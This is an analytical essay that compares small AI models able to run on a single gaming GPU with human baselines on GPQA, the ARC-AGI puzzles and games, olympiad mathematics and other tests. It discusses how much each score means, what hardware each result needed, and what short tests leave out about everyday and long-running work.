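GPQA consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, written so that a web search is little help. Experts answer about 65% correctly and skilled non-experts 34%, according to Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* (2025). Guessing would score 25%, since each question has four options. Skilled non-experts do only nine points better than that, so an average adult would presumably do little better than guess.

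Epoch AI lists scores for gaming-card models on GPQA Diamond, a harder selection of these questions:

| Model | Released | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | October 2023 | 7 billion | 18% |
| Phi-3 Medium | April 2024 | 14 billion | 33% |
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 27 billion | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | September 2024 | 33 billion | 47% |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 15 billion | 57.5% |
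| EXAONE Deep 32B | March 2025 | 32 billion | 66% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | 32 billion | 74% |

Google's Gemma 2 27B was the first of these to score above 34%, and it fits on an RTX 4090 at 4 bits. But its lead was only about two points, and luck can easily move a score by six or seven because Diamond has only 198 questions. Qwen2.5 32B had a convincing lead three months later. It takes up about 17 GB at 4 bits, so it also fits on an RTX 4090 if the questions are short.

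A small model first scored above the experts' 65% in March 2025, but it is doubtful that it outperformed them. The human averages cover all 448 GPQA questions, not just the Diamond questions, which were chosen because experts agreed on the answers and most non-experts got them wrong. On the Diamond questions alone, experts would score more than 65% and non-experts less than 34%. The published averages therefore understate the small models' lead over non-experts and overstate any lead over experts.

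Neither date marks when a machine became smarter than a person. Gemma 2 27B was roughly as capable as the GPT-4 of June 2023, and GPT-4 got only 27% on the ten-ability profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, with no points for on-the-spot reasoning. GPQA depends heavily on textbook knowledge, and language models are trained on more textbooks than anyone has read. A model's score on one exam is also a poor guide to its score on another. Epoch AI gives Hunyuan 4B, a Tencent model from August 2025, 61% on GPQA Diamond, far above Gemma 2's 36%. But on the broader MMLU-Pro, Hunyuan 4B scored 52%, below the 57% that Gemma 2 had scored a year earlier.

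Small models may also have matched some exceptionally able people. The Fields Model Initiative, a non-profit research group in Vienna, says its model FM-Pochi-32B did well enough on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in summer 2026 to have earned a bronze medal. Each country sends its best school-age mathematicians to the Olympiad, and most adults would be unlikely to solve even one problem. The group reported the result in its own press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), and the test was separate from the official contest. The release doesn't name a card, but a model of that size fits on a gaming card at 4 bits.

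### Puzzles that nobody can revise for

People and machines can both pass an exam by remembering what they have read. François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to prevent this. He thinks of general intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, so each puzzle follows a different rule (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*).

A puzzle usually starts with three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, applying a hidden rule to the first grid produces the second. The rule might be to let loose objects fall or to delete everything except the largest shape. The solver then gets a new grid and has two attempts to produce the result with every cell correct. The puzzles require only ideas that children normally have by the age of four, such as small numbers and the notion of an object, and don't depend on language or factual knowledge.

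The human scores are not a reliable guide to how an average adult would do. Only two people tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and they scored 97% and 98%. For the harder ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, the organisers recruited non-experts from the general public and kept only puzzles that at least two of them had solved. The participants therefore solved 100% of the puzzles between them, but no individual got that score. Between two and ten people attempted each puzzle, so a puzzle could be kept even if eight out of ten people failed it. A trader commenting on Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* puts the average score at about 60%. That figure is unconfirmed, but it fits the selection rule much better than 100% does.

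#### Very small networks

Some of the systems that solve these puzzles are very small. The Tiny Recursive Model, which Jolicoeur-Martineau published in 2025, has 7 million parameters, which would take up 14 MB at 16 bits each. It produces a first answer and revises it up to 16 times. Before each revision, it repeatedly updates a set of working numbers using the puzzle and its current answer. It solved 45% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 8% of the ARC-AGI-2 ones.

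CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters and starts each puzzle untrained. It fits a new network to the puzzle's examples, which takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on an RTX 4070, a mid-range gaming card. It solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports nearly the same scores as the Tiny Recursive Model after an hour and a half of training on one RTX 5090.

The best single-GPU result on ARC-AGI-1 comes from a laboratory at the company Cognizant. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters that took just over four hours to train and answer the puzzles on one H100, a data-centre chip. It scored 76%, and eight of these networks together scored 80%. Both scores are well below those of the two human testers, but they may already be above an average adult's. However, the puzzles were public, and developers can adjust a system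 to public puzzles as often as they like. On ARC-AGI-2, the eight networks scored only 22%.

Other networks of this size have done somewhat better on ARC-AGI-2. *ARCANA* (2026) reports 32.5% with 48 million parameters. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a 76-million-parameter network reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

#### The contests

The ARC Prize contests are more trustworthy because they use hidden puzzles and fixed hardware. They take place on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, and entrants' systems can't use the internet during scoring. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), systems entered for ARC-AGI-2 can use up to four NVIDIA L4 GPUs, with 24 GB of memory each, for at most 12 hours.

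| Contest | Puzzles | Winning score |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% |

The 2024 figure is from ARC Prize (2024). The 2025 winners were two NVIDIA researchers who adapted a model with 4 billion parameters (NVIDIA, 2025). They generated many artificial puzzles to train it on, then trained it a little further on each new puzzle's examples. The model cost 20 cents per puzzle to run. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a data-centre model released that November, scored 31%, only seven points higher, at 81 cents per puzzle.

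Yi-Chia Chen, competing for the Fields Model Initiative, won in 2026, and Faisal reports that four teams passed 85%. A score of 91.25% is far above the trader's figure of 60% for people. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, another data-centre model, scored about the same in July, at 90.4%. The hidden puzzles may not have been the same, however.

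Although four L4s are not one GPU, together they have 96 GB of memory, the same as one RTX PRO 6000 workstation card. That card can also read its memory faster than all four L4s combined, so it could probably run any of the winning entries.

The machines work very differently from people, many of whom can solve one of these puzzles by looking at it. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, the general language model Qwen3.8-27B writes about 490 tokens a second on the four cards. An entry has to complete about 340 grids in 12 hours, so the model has time to write about 62,000 tokens of working for each grid, or some 46,000 words, the length of a short novel.

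#### Why solving puzzles is not enough

The Tiny Recursive Model can't read text or hold a conversation, so its scores don't indicate other abilities the way a person's would. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the contest systems as purpose-built, and Cognizant says its result doesn't mean specialised models can replace general ones.

A contest entry built on a general language model is a better candidate, because it can still read and write. But its extra training may improve little except how it handles coloured grids. Chollet and colleagues argue that even frontier models reason well mainly in areas their training covered thoroughly, and that human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in the same way.

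### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved all 135 games without preparation, while every frontier model tested at launch scored below 1%.

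Those two results are on different scales, because the AI's score depends on how many actions it takes:

score for a level = (actions by the baseline player ÷ actions by the AI)², up to a maximum of 1

A system that needs 100 actions where the baseline player needed 10 gets 1% for that level. The baseline player is the second best of ten first-time players. The second best of ten randomly chosen people is better, on average, than about 82% of the population. The organisers choose the baseline player separately for each game, and hardly anyone would be second best at all of them. A person who finished every level with 1.5 times as many actions as the baseline player would score 44%.

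A Manifold trader finished a game's eight levels in 469 actions, compared with a baseline of 577. He scored only 76.6%, because he was slower than the baseline on a couple of levels and the scoring cap gave him no credit for being faster on the others. ARC Prize later revised the baseline. According to another trader, an AI can now score up to 115%, but that still doesn't show what an average person would score.

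#### How small models did

The three entries that won prizes in the contest round ending on 30 June 2026 used general models small enough for a gaming card (ARC Prize, 2026). Tufa Labs' winning entry ran Qwen 3.6 27B, which explored each game by writing and running short Python programs. The other two ran Gemma 4 31B, which chose moves from pictures of the board. Tufa Labs found that giving the model hand-made tools made it play worse, so its entry relied less on specialised engineering than most of the puzzle solvers do.

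ARC Prize published no scores with that announcement, but Faisal reports that Tufa Labs later won the whole contest with 72.56%. Under the standard test conditions for commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%. These scores are only roughly comparable with Tufa Labs' result, because contest teams write their own supporting software.

The June winner probably ran on one GPU. ARC Prize offers entrants two T4s, one P100 or an RTX 6000, according to its contest documentation. Tufa Labs stored its model at 8 bits per parameter, which takes 27 GB. That is too much for a P100, which has 16 GB, and would leave very little room for context on two T4s, which have 32 GB between them. Only the RTX 6000 has enough memory to run the model comfortably. Faisal doesn't report which model or card produced the final 72.56%.

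A person who took 17% more actions than the baseline on every level would also score about 73%. The baseline player is better than most people, so the average player probably takes more than 17% extra, and the winning system may well have beaten them. This is likely but unconfirmed, because there is no published average for ordinary players.

Good scores can also come from methods that most people wouldn't call intelligent. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) tested two tiny Qwen models on five games, but its author's separate contest entry relied on a program that searches through sequences of actions and on stored solutions worked out in advance. The author reported a score of 30% for that entry, when the best public system scored about 13%. Specialised software can also fail completely on a new game. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using hand-made software, scored 97.1% on a familiar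 game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

### Conversation, everyday reasoning and computer use

The human baseline in a Turing test is the person the judges also talk to. Ethan Mollick counted a pass by GPT-4.5, but OpenAI ran that model in data centres and never released it for download, so the result doesn't show when an AI on a single GPU could pass.

Memory shouldn't stop a small model from passing. Two hours of non-stop talk comes to about 20,000 words, less than half of what a 32-billion-parameter model can hold in context on a gaming card. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, so if the 12-month lag also applies to conversation, a model on a gaming card would have matched it in early 2026. But the lag comes from other kinds of test, and the judges' verdicts on GPT-4.5 can't confirm that it applies to conversation.

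SimpleBench is closer to the everyday intelligence that many people have in mind. Its 200 multiple-choice questions cover space and time, social situations and trick wording. Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 85% or higher* gives scores of 83.7% for people, whom it doesn't describe, and 62.4% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. Even if the best gaming-card model of April 2026 matched this data-centre model, it would still be about 21 points behind people. By then, small models had been beating skilled non-experts on graduate-level science for well over a year, so beating people on science questions may not mean that a model matches them in everyday reasoning.

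Computer use would be another good test. In OSWorld, a model has to operate ordinary desktop programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as office workers do. A small model's exam scores are a poor guide to whether it can do this, because one wrong click partway through can make the whole task fail.

### Equal scores, unequal models

The crossing dates for exams rest on the assumption that a small model with a good score is as capable as a large one with the same score. The table uses data from Epoch AI to check this. It pairs gaming-card models with frontier models that had similar scores on GPQA Diamond, then compares their ratings from LMArena's voters. These work like chess ratings, so the gap between two models predicts the share of votes the higher-rated one will win.

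| Gaming-card model | Frontier model | Gap on LMArena | Expected votes for the frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (57.5%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 (54%) | 82 points | 62% |
| Qwen3-32B (67%) | GPT-4.1 (67%) | 60 points | 59% |
| QwQ-32B (59%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 (60%) | 31 points | 54% |
| gpt-oss-20b (62%) | o1-mini (60%) | 5 points | 51% |

The small model is behind in all four pairs, but usually not by much. The gap is widest for Phi-4, which beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the exam but would lose to it in about five out of eight votes. The gap is narrowest with o1-mini, which was itself a smaller, cheaper version of another model. These are only four pairs, and voters mostly ask short questions, so the gap could be wider on difficult work.

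Large models can have the same problem. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the previous record. The Decoder compared this with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, where it only tied with two other models. It worked out the rules of a conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Anthropic's previous Opus model when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with the model having practised on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained it on.

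### What short tests leave out

Most of these tests take minutes per question, but an average person can hold down a job for years. The best evidence on longer work comes from frontier models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain kinds of code.

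An agent that succeeds at 35% of day-long tasks would complete five in a row about once in 190 attempts, if its failures were independent and nobody corrected them. These figures include no small models. A model a year behind the frontier would presumably do worse.

But OpenAI's tasks are jobs for professional AI researchers. An average adult would fail nearly all of them, however long they had, so a 35% success rate is far above the standard in the question. We lack a test of long jobs that ordinary people can do, such as running a shop for a week or organising a relative's move. People might do much better than AI on such a test, and it would be much more relevant than tests of graduate science or AI research.

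#### Learning on the job

A new employee can usually avoid repeating a mistake the next day. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it can use a correction only while the correction is in its context or its notes. In long games, the system that won the June prize on ARC-AGI-3 deletes its oldest messages and keeps only its instructions and recent history. The second-place system writes itself a summary about every ten steps.

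A system's score can depend heavily on how it keeps track of what it has done. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with software that preserved its reasoning between moves, 30 points more than under the standard conditions. For Gemini 4 Argon, the difference was 48 points. A computer with a single GPU can store such records on an ordinary disk, but the model still has to find the relevant part and fit it into its limited context.

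The 2025 contest winners used a more direct method, changing the model's parameters for each new puzzle. This shows that a small system can learn from three examples on modest hardware, but not that it could learn a whole job this way and retain what it learned a month earlier.

#### Perception

Most puzzle systems receive an ARC grid as a list of numbers, so they don't have to interpret an image as people do. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, some contestants' systems do work from images. Tufa Labs gave its model a picture of the board, the same board as text and a tool for zooming in, and credited much of its progress to models that handle images well. But a board of coloured squares is much simpler than a scene such as a kitchen, and GPT-5 was 18 points behind people on the spatial test that Khoja and Hiscott cite.

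#### People make mistakes too

People get far from perfect scores on these tests. Experts get about a third of GPQA questions wrong, people miss one in six on SimpleBench, and the average member of the public may fail two out of five ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. People also get tired and bored, whereas a contest entry can work through 340 grids in 12 hours without a break. If a small model made as many mistakes as an average person, it would be unfair to count them as proof that it was less intelligent.

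This reply works well for short tests but is weaker for long jobs, because people tend to notice when something has gone badly wrong and ask for help. A machine that works for 12 hours on a misunderstanding only makes the mistake worse. A fair test would therefore count how often each side recovers from errors, as well as how often it makes them.

### Crossing dates by test

A blank in the last column means only that the evidence above doesn't establish a crossing. It doesn't show that small models lose. For GPQA and the Mathematical Olympiad, the card listed could hold the model at 4 bits, but the developers may have tested the model on larger hardware.

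| Test | People and their score | Small system's score | Hardware | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Skilled non-experts, 34% | 36%, then 47% | RTX 4090 | June to September 2024 |
| GPQA | Experts, 65% | 66% on the harder Diamond questions | RTX 5090 | March 2025, doubtful |
| Mathematical Olympiad problems | Bronze medallists | Bronze standard, self-reported | RTX 5090 | Summer 2026 |
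| ARC-AGI-1 | Two testers, 97% and 98% | 80%, September 2026 | One H100 | |
| ARC-AGI-2 | General public, about 60%, unconfirmed | 91.25% | Four L4s | By December 2026, but on four GPUs |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Second best of ten players, 100% | 72.56%, December 2026 | Contest machine, card not named | |
| Turing test | The people in the conversation | | | |
| SimpleBench | Unspecified group, 83.7% | | | |
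| OSWorld | | | | |
| Everyday jobs lasting days | | | | |
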